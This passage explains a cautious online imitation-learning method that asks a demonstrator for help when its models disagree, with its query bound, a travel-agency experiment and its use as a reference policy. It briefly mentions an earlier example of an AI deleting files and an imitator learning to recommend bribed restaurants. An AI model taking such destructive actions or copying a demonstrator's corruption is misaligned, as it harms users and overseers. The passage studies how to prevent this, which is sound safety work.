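Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. It keeps a set of plausible models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability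 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If any plausible model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator won't take it on its own.

A parameter α sets how unlikely a model must be before the imitator ignores it. Let *w* be the initial weight of the true model, |*A*| the number of actions and $\theta_t$ the chance of asking at step *t*. The imitator keeps the true model in its set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, and

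$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator asks for help less often over time. While the true model stays in the set, the imitator never causes anything the demonstrator would never cause. Unlike most theory of imitation, the result doesn't require restarts, so it covers cases such as a car that can't start over after a crash.

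In a simulated travel agency, the imitator learned how an employee chose restaurants for three demanding clients, starting with about half a million possible models. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The bound is far too loose to predict this, since it only limits the sum to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ when all the models start out equally likely.

This imitator would also make a better reference policy. It never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within a given KL of it is at least as close to the demonstrator. The file deletion in the earlier example could not happen, because the cautious imitator would give it a probability of zero. However, nobody knows how to approximate the method for a large language model. The method also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models considered, which is unrealistic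 when the demonstrator is a person. And a policy held this close to human behavior may lose some of its ability to do better than people.

Asking for help also doesn't correct the demonstrator's faults. If the travel agent took bribes from certain restaurants, the imitator would learn to recommend them. It would soon stop asking about them, because it asks only when it is unsure what the agent would do, not when the agent might be wrong. More demonstrations from the same agent would only make the copy more accurate, but a client who compared two recommendations could mark the bribed one as worse.
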